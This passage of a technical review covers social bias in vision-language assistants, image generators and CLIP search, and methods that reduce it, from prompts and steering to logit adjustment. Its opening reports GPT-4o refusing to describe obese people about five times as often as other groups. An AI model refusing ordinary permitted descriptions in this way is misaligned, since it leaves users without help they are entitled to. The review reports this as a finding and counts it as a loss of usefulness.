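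Refusals can also depend on who is in the picture. Howard and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused to describe obese people 4% to 6% of the time, about five times as often as it refused to describe other groups in the same comparison. They attribute part of the model's low toxicity score to these refusals, which also made it less useful for pictures of obese people.

To avoid refusals, Hirota and colleagues presented a FairFace portrait as the user's own picture and asked for something unrelated to the person in it, such as a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a technical term or the answer to an exam question. None of the models they checked refused, but all 20 models in the full study responded differently depending on the user's apparent gender and race. In stories, for example, mechanics were more common for male users and nurses for female users.

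The score for stories measures how unevenly each job, personality trait or other characteristic is divided between groups of users. It ranges from 0 for an even split to 100 if a characteristic appears for only one group. GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race. The 16 open models scored between 21 and 48 for gender. Hirota and colleagues left out age because it can be appropriate to adapt an answer to a child, for instance.

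One fairness instruction was tested on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The instruction, a sentence from Howard and colleagues about not judging people by their race, gender, age or body type, lowered the gender score for stories from 27.32 to 25.22. For two genders, this is like moving from a 64–36 split to a 63–37 split.

The small effect has several possible explanations besides a bias that is hard to change with instructions. An instruction not to judge people doesn't clearly apply to inventing a character. The model may also match the character's gender to the user's, which Hirota and colleagues accept as personalisation, and then give the character a stereotypical job. Chance also raises the score. A job that appears in only ten stories would score about 25 on average even if the user's gender had no influence. If rare jobs count as much as common ones, as the published formula implies, even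 an unbiased model would score well above 0. The instruction may then have reduced the real bias by a larger share than it reduced the score.

*GGSS* (2026), which proposes a method for steering an assistant's internal activations, tested a more direct instruction that told the model to rely only on relevant visual evidence and not let perceived race, ethnicity or gender influence the answer. Results varied across models and tasks, and bias sometimes increased. Although the instruction served as a baseline for the competing steering method, the finding agrees with the mixed results of Howard and colleagues.

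### Closed models

Users of closed commercial models can usually change only the prompt, so fairness instructions matter most for these models. A limited search found no published test of such instructions on the closed models of 2026. Girrbach and colleagues' method would be hard to apply to them because it needs answer probabilities that companies generally don't provide.

Some closed models do have biases that an instruction would need to correct. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. They edited the faces in 48 real photographs to show ten combinations of race and gender, leaving the clothes, pose and background the same. The models had to choose between two versions of a photograph.

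When asked who appeared to earn more, the models favoured men, and they often ranked Black women lowest. When asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching, they favoured women. A useful instruction would therefore have to correct biases in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because the models refused to answer. The share they kept was similar for men and women, so refusals probably did not cause the gender differences.

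### Examples in the prompt

Users can also show an assistant a few examples of the task before asking their question. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) gave six open assistants up to eight example pictures with captions or answers. Some sets of examples showed only men, some only women and some both. They then compared how often the assistants made mistakes about men and about women.

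The examples strongly affected pronouns. Without examples, MiniCPM's error rate on pictures of one person at work was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples showing only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. On pictures of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women after eight male examples, but for 9.7% after eight female ones.

Captions shifted in the same direction, but by a point or two only. In question answering, where the answers rarely involve gendered words, the gender of the examples made almost no difference.

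Balanced examples are safer than one-sided ones, but they aren't necessarily better than no examples. The table shows how Phi-3.5-Vision described people in COCO photographs. A negative gap means more errors about women.

| Eight examples showing | Error rate for men minus women (points) |
|---|---|
| No examples | −0.09 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | −0.75 |
| A random selection | −1.01 |
| Only men | −1.88 |
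| Only women | +2.14 |
| The most similar images | −2.25 |

The random examples and the most similar examples came from a pool with about twice as many men as women. Examples did make the captions much closer to those written by people, so a user who wants that style may accept some extra bias. Standard measures of caption quality hardly changed when the gender gap did, so a user could not rely on them to detect the problem.

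Xiang and colleagues then replaced the example photographs with pictures that an image generator had made from the same captions. This made the models mention gender less often, so the researchers counted only captions that did mention it. The gender gap shrank in three of the four models they tested. It fell most in Phi-3.5-Vision with eight female examples, from 2.53 points to 1.63. Most other changes were below half a point, and a few gaps widened slightly.

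This experiment used only male or only female examples. It shows that synthetic pictures can weaken a bias that one-sided examples introduce, but not that they reduce the model's original bias.

### System prompts in image generators

Some recent image generators interpret the user's description with a language model instead of CLIP's text encoder. The developer gives this language model a system prompt, a standing instruction that is typically to add visual detail. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested four such generators and four without a language model on 1,024 descriptions, such as "a botanist". The generators with a language model followed the descriptions more closely, but their pictures were more skewed by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance.

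The system prompt contributes to the skew. When the researchers decoded the language model's internal representation of a neutral description back into text, the text often contained gendered words. Such words were much less common when the researchers removed the system prompt. The demographic details in the decoded text matched those in the generated picture 64% of the time.

Removing the system prompt had only a small effect on the pictures themselves. In the table, 0 means that the pictures for a description are spread evenly across groups, and 1 means that they all show the same group.

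| Generator | System prompt | Gender | Age | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Default | 0.925 | 0.978 | 0.826 |
| Qwen-Image | None | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.809 |
| Qwen-Image | FairPro | 0.816 | 0.958 | 0.741 |
| SANA 1.5 | Default | 0.906 | 0.946 | 0.828 |
| SANA 1.5 | None | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.799 |
| SANA 1.5 | FairPro | 0.771 | 0.933 | 0.709 |

Park and colleagues propose FairPro, in which the language model first considers which stereotypes each request might trigger, then writes a new system prompt to counter them. If the user asks for "a female data engineer", FairPro keeps the gender and encourages variety only in what the user left open. It reduced skew for gender and ethnicity more than for age, but all the scores remained far from those of an even split. The ethnicity score could not reach exactly 0, however, because ten pictures per description cannot be divided evenly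 among seven groups.

Compared with the default system prompt, a fixed fairness instruction raised the average bias score on simple occupation descriptions from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA 1.5. FairPro lowered the scores to 0.804 and 0.746, although SANA's pictures matched their descriptions slightly less well. The fixed instruction may have done worse because a general instruction does not identify the stereotype that a particular description triggers.

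Changing the user's description instead of the system prompt also had little effect. For example, the language model rewrote "a doctor" as "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which did not specify anything about the person. Across the occupation descriptions, this lowered Qwen-Image's score only to 0.850 and raised SANA's to 0.862. FairPro works best for developers and for users who run an open generator themselves, since users of a hosted service usually cannot replace its system prompt.

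## Correcting an assistant's answers while it writes them

An instruction changes the text an assistant receives. Anyone with a copy of the model can also change its computations while it answers. An assistant writes one token at a time. For each one, it passes the image, the question and the answer so far through a stack of layers, which compute lists of activations. The last layer then gives every token *i* in the vocabulary a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

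$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The assistant writes its answer one token at a time, adding each token to the answer before picking the next. A correction can change the activations inside the model's layers, or the token scores and probabilities computed at the end.

Researchers use such corrections to stop an assistant from mentioning a person's race, gender or age when nobody asked. They also use them to make it treat groups alike, for example by describing them equally favourably, whether or not it mentions the attribute. Removing the mentions doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since an assistant that never writes "she" could still describe women in pictures as less competent than men.

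### Steering the activations

*Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time* (Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues, 2024) mainly addresses the first aim. Its method, PAR (Protected Attribute Removal), asks the assistant for the race, gender or age of people in 256 synthetic pictures and records its activations at one middle layer. It also records activations at that layer for 256 ordinary image-prompt pairs that don't involve the attribute. The steering vector is the difference between the two average activations. While the assistant writes, PAR removes this direction from the activations at every layer of the language model, using the same orthogonal projection that other researchers applied to CLIP's embeddings. The vector should capture the model's tendency to mention the attribute, but it may also capture other differences between the two sets, such as the kind of picture or question.

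A second version, PARzero, needs no example images. It finds a small change to the representation of the user's image that would raise the scores of words for the attribute. It makes that change once and uses the resulting shift in activations as the steering vector.

The researchers tested both versions on LLaVA-1.5 and Llama-3.2, an assistant from Meta. They used open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe the image in detail. The pictures came from FACET, COCO and SocialCounterfactuals, the synthetic collection that Howard and colleagues had used. GPT-4o counted how often the answers mentioned each attribute, and the table shows these counts per 1,000 answers.

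| Pictures and attribute | LLaVA, original | LLaVA, PAR | LLaVA, PARzero | Llama, original | Llama, PAR | Llama, PARzero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals, race | 235 | 46 | 257 | 437 | 194 | 329 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, age | 771 | 365 | 783 | 869 | 893 | 792 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, gender | 1,103 | 842 | 945 | 1,641 | 1,564 | 1,312 |
| FACET, race | 21 | 1 | 23 | 136 | 24 | 77 |
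| FACET, age | 242 | 102 | 257 | 246 | 125 | 162 |
| FACET, gender | 1,095 | 949 | 1,117 | 2,169 | 2,800 | 1,872 |
| COCO, race | 82 | 17 | 68 | 202 | 69 | 163 |
| COCO, gender | 2,689 | 2,269 | 2,672 | 3,396 | 3,589 | 3,801 |

PAR lowered mentions of race by 56% to 95% and roughly halved mentions of age in three of four tests. It was much weaker for gender, and with Llama it raised gender mentions on FACET by 29%. English pronouns and common nouns such as "man" carry gender, so describing a person almost always involves many small decisions about gender. PARzero had little effect on LLaVA, where five of the eight counts rose slightly. Asking Llama to rewrite its answer without bias lowered gender mentions on COCO to 1,180, far fewer than with either steering method.

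The counts depend heavily on the counting method. Ratzlaff and colleagues also searched for word pairs that begin with terms such as "white" or "black", and checked the most frequent pairs by hand. This search found 635 mentions of race per 1,000 of LLaVA's original answers on FACET, while GPT-4o found 21. The search probably still counted many descriptions of clothes and objects.

A steered answer can also convey the same information in other words. In one of the researchers' examples, LLaVA originally described "a black man", and with PARzero it described a man with dark skin. In another, steering removed "elderly" from the description of a woman selling bananas, but the new answer called her a native of India.

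### Silence about a group and equal treatment of it

To test for equal treatment, Ratzlaff and colleagues counted answers with a negative tone for each racial group in SocialCounterfactuals. With the original LLaVA, the most and least affected groups differed by 20 negative answers per 1,000. PAR reduced the difference to 14 and PARzero to 11, even though PARzero slightly increased mentions of race in answers about these pictures. With Llama, PARzero lowered mentions of race by a quarter, but the difference in tone grew from 41 to 49. Fewer mentions of race therefore did not reliably go with a more equal tone, though the researchers give no margins of error, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

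Steering with PAR also changed how often the assistants correctly mentioned a person's occupation. LLaVA did so 13% to 30% less often on SocialCounterfactuals, depending on which attribute PAR removed, while Llama's correct mentions on FACET rose by about 40% when PAR removed age or gender. When asked directly for the occupation, both models were about as accurate with PAR as without it, so PAR seems to affect what the assistants mention without being asked more than what they can recognise. GPT-4o judged that LLaVA's descriptions matched the picture about as often with PAR as without it (71.8% against 70.5% on SocialCounterfactuals, and 64.3% against 64.5% on COCO).

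### Adjusting the scores of gendered words

Jung, Chai and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Logit Adjustment for Debiasing Multimodal Language Models*, leave the activations alone and change the scores of individual tokens. (Two of the three also developed SFID.) Their method, ALA, compares two numbers between −1 and 1. One, *s*, is the gender that a classifier predicts from the image. The other, α, is the gender that a second classifier predicts from the answer so far. Each token *i* also has a fixed score $\beta_i$ for how strongly it signals one gender. ALA does nothing if the next token is neutral. If it is gendered, ALA changes the scores to

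$$z_i'=z_i-\lambda(\alpha-s)\beta_i$$

Suppose +1 stands for male and −1 for female, and λ is 2, the value that worked best in the researchers' tests. The picture shows a woman (*s* = −1), but the text so far suggests a man (α = 0.8). If β is 0.9 for "he" and −0.9 for "she", the score of "he" falls by 2 × 1.8 × 0.9 = 3.24 and that of "she" rises by the same amount, which makes the odds of "she" against "he" about 650 times higher.

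Jung and colleagues call this bias alignment, because it makes the text match the picture. Their other version, neutralisation, sets the target to 0 and lowers the scores of all gendered words. In the example, the scores of "he" and "she" would both fall by 1.44. The odds between them would stay the same, but the odds of a neutral word over either one would rise about fourfold.

The researchers asked three assistants to describe FACET photographs that each showed one person. The table shows how often their answers gave the wrong gender, in percent, and the difference between the error rates for men and women, in percentage points.

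| Assistant | Correction | Wrong gender | Difference between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Alignment | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Neutralisation | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| PaliGemma | None | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| PaliGemma | Alignment | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PaliGemma | Neutralisation | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Alignment | 1.9 | 0.4 |
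| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Neutralisation | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Neutral wording counts as correct in this test, so neutralisation scores well whenever it removes gender from an answer. The near-zero error rate for Qwen doesn't show that the model recognises gender better. Alignment is the fairer test of accuracy, but its improvements were small and within the margins of error.

Alignment preserved accuracy on a direct question about gender, which stayed at 87.0% for LLaVA and 85.3% for PaliGemma. CLIP-clip gave fewer wrong genders than ALA in PaliGemma's descriptions, but lowered the model's accuracy on the direct question by 2.6 points for women. The researchers did not test neutralisation on this question, where it would work against any correct answer. Neutralisation can also damage grammar, as when "his arms" became "it's arms" in a caption of a baby holding a stuffed animal.

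ALA can also be used to make a model treat groups equally. Jung and colleagues had models describe people in SocialCounterfactuals with five keywords, and set the target to "not toxic" for everyone. The largest difference in toxicity between racial groups fell by 39% in PaliGemma but only 8% in LLaVA, whose descriptions had little toxicity before correction. They apparently measured toxicity with the same classifier that guided the correction, which favours the method.

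The two classifiers are small, so ALA made LLaVA only 1.2% slower. Jung and colleagues left steering out of their comparison because steering exceeded their computing resources. That concern applies to PARzero, which must compute a gradient through the model for the user's image, but PAR's vector can be calculated once in advance.

### Combining answers for different versions of a person

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, CED, that aims directly at equal treatment. CED compares the assistant's next-token probabilities for the real picture with those for an imagined version in which the person belongs to another group. It creates that version by shifting the image's internal representation along a direction that separates the groups, rather than by editing the picture. It learns this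 direction from 1,000 labelled images per group. For race, it makes one version for each of the other groups.

For each token, CED then:

1. Reads the next-token scores for all versions at several middle and late layers.
2. Selects the layer where the versions disagree most.
3. Combines their scores at that layer, with more weight on those it treats as more certain.
4. Rules out tokens that were very unlikely for the original picture.

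Suppose an assistant choosing between "nurse" and "doctor" gives "nurse" a probability of 80% for a picture of a woman and 40% for the same picture with a man. Averaging the two sets of scores behind these probabilities gives "nurse" 62%. The average is the same whichever picture is real and whichever is imagined, so the woman and the man get the same answer, provided that the shift changes only gender and both versions have equal weight.

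Xiao and colleagues tested this on pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in the worker's gender, asking each model to choose between two occupations. In LLaVA-1.5, the average difference in an occupation's probability between the paired pictures fell from 23.2 to 7.9 percentage points. It fell from 15.7 to 4.1 in Qwen3-VL and from 16.2 to 9.1 in InternVL2. Accuracy rose slightly in LLaVA-1.5 and by 2.7 points in InternVL2, but fell by 1.7 points in Qwen3-VL.

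To test for racial bias, the researchers had the assistants choose among faces from four racial groups to match a word. Without CED, LLaVA picked a Black person for "terrorist" 39% of the time and a White person 12%. With CED, the shares were 29% and 25%. Across three models and three types of words, the average departure from equal shares fell by 48%. The researchers did not test age. They chose the size of the shift separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the test data, so a developer may need labelled examples to tune it.

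CED can narrow the gap between two people while reversing which of them is at a disadvantage. In one pair of pictures, LLaVA gave the correct answer, "legal secretary", a probability of 94% for the first person and 77% for the second. With CED, the probability rose to 82% for the second person but fell to 76% for the first.

Processing several versions of the image slows the model down. LLaVA took 7.8 seconds to write 128 tokens with CED and 5.5 seconds without it, an increase of 42%. General ability changed little, with accuracy on MMBench falling by 0.9 points on average.

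### ViD and a score that needs decoding

*ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026; not the team that developed SPD) changes attention, the mechanism by which each token's representation draws on those of other tokens, rather than the scores or the steering direction. It strengthens the flow of information from the image to the text and weakens the influence of associations that the language model has learned from words. It does not compare groups or versions, so next-token probabilities change only because of the altered attention. ViD made the model less than 1% slower for answers of up to 512 tokens.

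On FACET, ViD lowered a gender-bias score for occupations from 0.1142 to 0.0974, a reduction of 14.7%. The reduction was 11.9% when the researchers combined occupation with skin tone, and 10.3% when they also included hair. These are moderate improvements from one training-free method, but the paper doesn't define the score precisely enough to tell how many fewer errors the model makes about people.

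The most striking result came from a different score, which rose from 0.6708 to 0.9978 for LLaVA's captions of COCO photographs. Zhao and colleagues say that 1 is ideal, but their formula gives a caption 0 if its gender matches the label and 1 if it doesn't, so 0.9978 would mean that nearly every caption was wrong. The score is more likely the share of captions with the right gender, among those that mention one. If so, LLaVA's original score of 0.9274 on FACET would mean 7.3% errors, close to the 6.1% that Jung and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5.

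If so, caption accuracy rose from 67% to 99.8%. The starting figure may be low partly because the word-matching rule labels a caption female if it contains any female word, even if it also mentions a man. The original model mentioned gender in every COCO caption, while ViD did so in 91%, and the accuracy figures exclude captions that don't mention it.

In a similar test on 5,000 FACET pictures, half of men and half of women, the answers omitted gender more often for men. ViD's answers identified 2,305 people as male and 2,486 as female, with a score of 0.9908. If the score is accuracy, about 44 of these answers were wrong, so at least 151 of the 209 answers without a gender were about men. The assistant still made far fewer mistakes than before, when its score was 0.9274.

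### Over-correction and selective neutrality

In PAR's test, every drop in mentions of gender counts as an improvement. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree with that aim in *BioPro*, arguing that a caption should avoid gender only when the picture leaves it unclear, for example because the person is facing away. Removing gender when the picture makes it clear is over-correction.

BioPro finds gender directions from 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that differ mainly in gender. It then measures how strongly the assistant's combined representation of image and text points along the main gender direction. A value above a set threshold suggests that gender is visible, so BioPro leaves the representation unchanged. Otherwise, it projects the gender directions out of the representation. The researchers set the threshold with labelled COCO images.

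The table shows the percentage of COCO captions that contained a gendered word. The instruction told the assistant not to assign a gender when the picture was ambiguous, and the figures are for the wording that reduced gendered words more.

| Assistant | Correction | Gender unclear | Gender clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 36.2 | 80.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Instruction | 16.3 | 54.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | BioPro for every image | 20.3 | 61.9 |
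| LLaVA-1.5 | BioPro with selection | 23.0 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | None | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Instruction | 7.1 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | BioPro for every image | 11.3 | 55.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | BioPro with selection | 12.3 | 64.1 |

Selection reduced the over-correction but didn't eliminate it. In LLaVA-NeXT, BioPro removed gendered words from 3.6% of the captions where they were unwanted and from 8.5% of those where Lin and colleagues wanted to keep them. The instruction was more effective for unclear pictures, but the assistants also applied it to many clear ones. The measure counts any gendered word, so it doesn't show whether the remaining words were correct.

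Image generation needs a different kind of neutrality from captioning, because a caption can say "person" but a generated person usually looks male or female. When the FLUX.1-dev generator was given "a photo of a person who works as" one of ten stereotyped occupations, on average 93.2% of its pictures showed the more common gender. Projection alone reduced this only to 92.1%, so BioPro also moves the description towards the under-represented gender, which lowered the share to 67.8%. When the description specified a gender, only 0.2% of the pictures showed the wrong one.

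### Fair answers with skewed confidence

An assistant can give a fair answer while its probabilities still favour one group. Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, asked assistants questions such as which gender is more likely to do a better job as a computer scientist. The options included "male", "female", "both" and "equal", and an answer counted as fair if it favoured neither group. The researchers also examined the probabilities of the two groups alone. If *p* is the first group's share of their combined probability, the imbalance is

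$$\text{KL}=p\ln\frac{p}{0.5}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}$$

It is 0 for an even split and 0.69 if one group has all the probability. The table shows results for one of the two image datasets.

| Assistant | Correction | Fair answers, race | KL, race | Fair answers, gender | KL, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 45% | 0.245 | 55% | 0.235 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | LoRA fine-tuning | 50% | 0.319 | 57% | 0.308 |
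| LLaVA-1.5-13B | RES-FAIR | 56% | 0.233 | 68% | 0.221 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | None | 73% | 0.129 | 75% | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | LoRA fine-tuning | 70% | 0.238 | 80% | 0.208 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | RES-FAIR | 81% | 0.042 | 86% | 0.027 |

Fine-tuning raised the share of fair answers in 9 of 16 comparisons across four large models, two collections and two attributes, but it made the probabilities more lopsided in all 16. For gender in Qwen2.5-VL, fair answers rose from 75% to 80%, while the imbalance grew from the equivalent of a 74–26 split to 81–19. Recording only the chosen answer would not reveal this imbalance, which could matter if a user rephrased the question or left out the neutral options.

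RES-FAIR, the researchers' own correction, sorts activations inside the model by whether they lead to fair or biased answers, then removes the average biased direction and strengthens the fair one. The printed formula would delete everything except the fair direction, so the tested version must keep more. RES-FAIR improved both measures in all 16 comparisons, and accuracy on general questions about images fell by at most 0.3 points. With poorly chosen settings, though, Qwen2.5-VL produced phrases such as "genders are no not non-equal".

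Lan and colleagues describe the more even probabilities as better calibration, but their test cannot measure calibration in the usual sense, which means that a model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The test compares probabilities with an even split, not with how often answers are correct. It is also easy to make probabilities more even without changing any answer. Raising Qwen2.5-VL's temperature setting, which flattens all its probabilities, lowered the gender imbalance from 0.116 to 0.031, almost as much as RES-FAIR did.

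## Whether the reductions carry over to new data, attributes and tasks

Most of the reductions described so far were reported by the researchers who developed the method, using test images they chose. Later papers that compare several methods are the closest thing to an independent check, but nearly all of them also propose their own method, which their authors have more reason to tune than the competing ones. The comparisons also overlap. Han and colleagues report gender and age scores for three competing methods that exactly match those of Zhang and colleagues, so they are probably the same measurements rather than a second confirmation.

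Researchers who test a rival method can get a different result from its developers, even with the same model and image collection. SFID, which overwrites the coordinates most closely tied to gender, lowered the average gender gap on FACET from 11.1 to 9.6 points in its developers' test with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Lian and colleagues found almost no change, with a gap of 9.3 points without SFID and 9.4 with it. They included only the 18 of 52 occupations that had at least 1,000 images, so SFID may help mainly with the rarer ones.

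### One comparison on everyday photographs

The table shows search results with CLIP's ViT-L/14 from Lian and colleagues' comparison, which covers the most methods. MaxSkew is measured over the top 1,000 results, and recall, in percent, over the top five. "Partial removal" is Lian and colleagues' own method. FairerCLIP trains a correction on labelled images.

| Correction | Flickr30K, gender MaxSkew | COCO, gender and skin tone MaxSkew | Flickr30K recall | COCO recall |
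|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 0.134 | 91.0 | 83.8 |
| Learned tokens | 0.129 | 0.128 | 87.2 | 77.2 |
| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 0.099 | 87.7 | 76.1 |
| SFID | 0.136 | 0.132 | 86.8 | 77.4 |
| FairerCLIP | 0.122 | 0.102 | 87.9 | 76.8 |
| Projection alone | 0.141 | 0.136 | 84.4 | 74.5 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.143 | 0.138 | 85.3 | 75.2 |
| Partial removal | 0.118 | 0.101 | 90.4 | 81.1 |

On Flickr30K, every method cut gender skew by 30% to 42%. On COCO, where the groups combine gender with skin tone, three methods cut skew by about a quarter and the other four changed it by less than 5%. The small increases in skew with projection are within the reported margins, so it is safer to conclude that projection had no effect on COCO than that it did harm.

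The rival methods also made search worse, lowering recall by 3 to 7 points on Flickr30K and by 6 to 9 points on COCO. Partial removal lowered it by 0.6 points on Flickr30K and 2.7 points on COCO. Berg and colleagues had reported that their learned tokens slightly raised recall in a smaller version of CLIP, but here the tokens lowered it by almost 4 points on Flickr30K.

Lian and colleagues argue that learned tokens, SFID and FairerCLIP perform poorly on full-body photographs with varied scenes because they rely on collections of cropped faces, such as FairFace, for training data. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* offers some support for this, finding that most of the top gender coordinates in FairFace differ from those in FACET.

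Training on faces doesn't explain the search results well. FairerCLIP and CLIP-clip both need labelled images, yet they were among the three methods that worked on COCO. Projection did worst on COCO, although it uses no images and so cannot be harmed by training on faces. On Flickr30K, which also consists of everyday scenes, the methods fitted to faces did better than projection.

COCO also has four groups where Flickr30K has two, and its small pool of images limits how far any score can change. Lian and colleagues don't report results for gender alone on COCO, so we can't tell from their results whether a failure is due to the new photographs or the more complex attribute.

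The pattern also depends on the model. The next table adds ResNet-50 and BLIP, a vision-language model with a different design. The FACET gap is the average equal-opportunity gap between men and women, in percentage points.

| Model | COCO skew, original | SFID | Calibrated projection | FACET gap, original | SFID | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.134 | 0.132 | 0.138 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
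| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.133 | 0.127 | 0.110 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| BLIP | 0.151 | 0.125 | 0.137 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Calibrated projection failed on COCO only with ViT-L/14. With ResNet-50 it lowered skew by 17%, and with BLIP it slightly narrowed the gap on FACET as well. Someone could reasonably recommend or reject the method depending on which model they tested.

No method reduced the gap much for the worst occupation on FACET. The gap started at 48 to 50 points, depending on the model, and stayed at or above 44 points in all 24 combinations of eight methods and three models.

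CLIP-clip, the oldest method in the search comparison, had the lowest skew in all six searches (two collections with three models). Lian and colleagues' method, partial removal, also did well. It came second every time, kept more recall than CLIP-clip and needed no labels. The FACET results call for caution, though. With ResNet-50 and BLIP, all seven rival methods lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, by 7 to 11 points, while partial removal lowered it by at most 0.6. With ViT-L/14, the same rivals lost only 1 to 2 points. Seven methods that work so differently are unlikely to all lower the score by similar amounts, so part of the loss may come from how the comparison was set up.

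Results on CelebA's hair-color task depend on the choice of score. Chuang and colleagues reported that calibrated projection raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the worst group by 3.3 points. In Lian and colleagues' test, the F1 score fell from 54.0 to 50.1. The largest gap between four groups defined by gender and age, averaged over the two hair-color classes, rose from 25.1 to 26.1 points. The teams used different groups, class descriptions and scores, so these findings don't contradict each other, but they show that a method's result on one test is a poor guide to its result on the next.

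### Moving from one face collection to another

Zhang and colleagues tested whether each correction transfers to new data by training it on FairFace or UTKFace, then measuring it on the other dataset and on FACET. The table shows gender MaxSkew after training on FairFace. The joint correction is their own module, which aligns the biased parts of the text and image embeddings before removing them.

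| Model | Correction | FairFace | UTKFace | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 0.218 | 0.114 | 0.478 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.478 |
| ViT-B/16 | Joint correction | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.446 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 0.185 | 0.066 | 0.487 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP-clip | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.482 |
| ViT-L/14 | Joint correction | 0.106 | 0.069 | 0.475 |

With ViT-B/16, the joint correction worked as well on UTKFace as on FairFace, which is better transfer than Berg and colleagues found for their tokens. With ViT-L/14, it did not reduce skew on UTKFace, where there was little to remove.

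The reductions were much smaller on FACET. Across four sizes of CLIP and both training collections, none of the three methods in the study (the third was calibrated projection) lowered gender skew by more than 14%. Even on the training images, from FairFace, the joint correction lowered age skew by only 7% to 14%.

Before correction, gender skew on FACET was nearly the same in all four sizes of CLIP, between 0.478 and 0.487, while on FairFace it ranged from 0.138 to 0.218. If skew is measured against equal shares of each gender, much of the FACET score may reflect the gender mix of the dataset's images. A correction that removed every gender association from the model would then still leave a large skew.

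To combine fairness and usefulness in one number, Zhang and colleagues propose ABLE (Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation):

$$\text{ABLE}=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{acc}}+\dfrac{1}{e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}}}$$

Here acc is accuracy on ImageNet. For a single query, $e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}$ is the expected share of the most over-represented group divided by its actual share, so it equals 1 when the results are balanced. ABLE is the harmonic mean of acc and $e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}$, so it is low if either is low. For gender in ViT-B/16, accuracy was 68.3% and MaxSkew was 0.218, which makes $e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}$ 0.80 and ABLE 73.9%. The joint correction raised ABLE to 78.4% and CLIP-clip raised it to 77.6%. Calibrated projection left it nearly unchanged at 73.8% because the loss in accuracy offset the gain in balance.

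ABLE helps identify that kind of trade-off, but it fixes the relative weight of accuracy and skew. A correction that removed all gender skew from ViT-B/16 could lower ImageNet accuracy by almost 10 points, to 58.6%, without worsening the score. An operator who needs accurate search might not accept that loss. Larger models also score higher, so uncorrected ViT-L/14 gets 79.1%, more than ViT-B/16 with its best correction. Zhang and colleagues calculate ABLE from skew on the training collection, so it doesn't measure transfer.

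### Correcting each search as it happens

Han and colleagues' method, RG-TTA (Reward-Gated Test-Time Adaptation), briefly retrains CLIP for each query and then restores the original weights, instead of applying a fixed correction. To decide whether a query needs correcting, it first takes the best-matching image and compares that image's similarity to the query with its average similarity to descriptions of the protected groups, such as "a man" and "a woman". If the difference is below 0.02, the image matches those descriptions almost as well as it matches the query, and the method turns on the fairness correction.

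The method then takes the 1,024 best-matching images and adjusts the text encoder in ten steps. Each image earns a reward for matching the query, minus a penalty proportional to

$$d=\sum_{c}\alpha_c\left(p_c-\frac{1}{C}\right)$$

where *C* is the number of groups, $p_c$ is group *c*'s share of the 1,024 images, and $\alpha_c$ is the estimated probability that this image belongs to the group. That estimate comes from the image's distance to each group's average embedding, which someone has to compute beforehand from a labelled collection. If 63% of the images show men, an image that clearly shows a man gets a penalty of 0.13 and one that clearly shows a woman gets a bonus of 0.13, before weighting. For queries that don't trigger the correction, the method takes three steps with ten images and rewards only the match.

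RG-TTA did much better than the other methods on FACET for gender, lowering skew by 72% to 90%, because it balances the images that the user is searching, even though its group averages come from another collection. For age, however, the improvement nearly vanished outside the collection that supplied the averages, as described in the section on trained additions. Results were more mixed in Han and colleagues' other set-ups.

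| Averages from | Model | UTKFace, age | FairFace, age | FACET, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.421 → 0.151 | 0.657 → 0.641 | 0.744 → 0.742 |
| UTKFace | ViT-B/32 | 0.412 → 0.127 | 0.617 → 0.385 | 0.752 → 0.741 |
| FairFace | ViT-B/16 | 0.421 → 0.245 | 0.657 → 0.526 | 0.744 → 0.742 |
| FairFace | ViT-B/32 | 0.412 → 0.245 | 0.617 → 0.523 | 0.752 → 0.743 |

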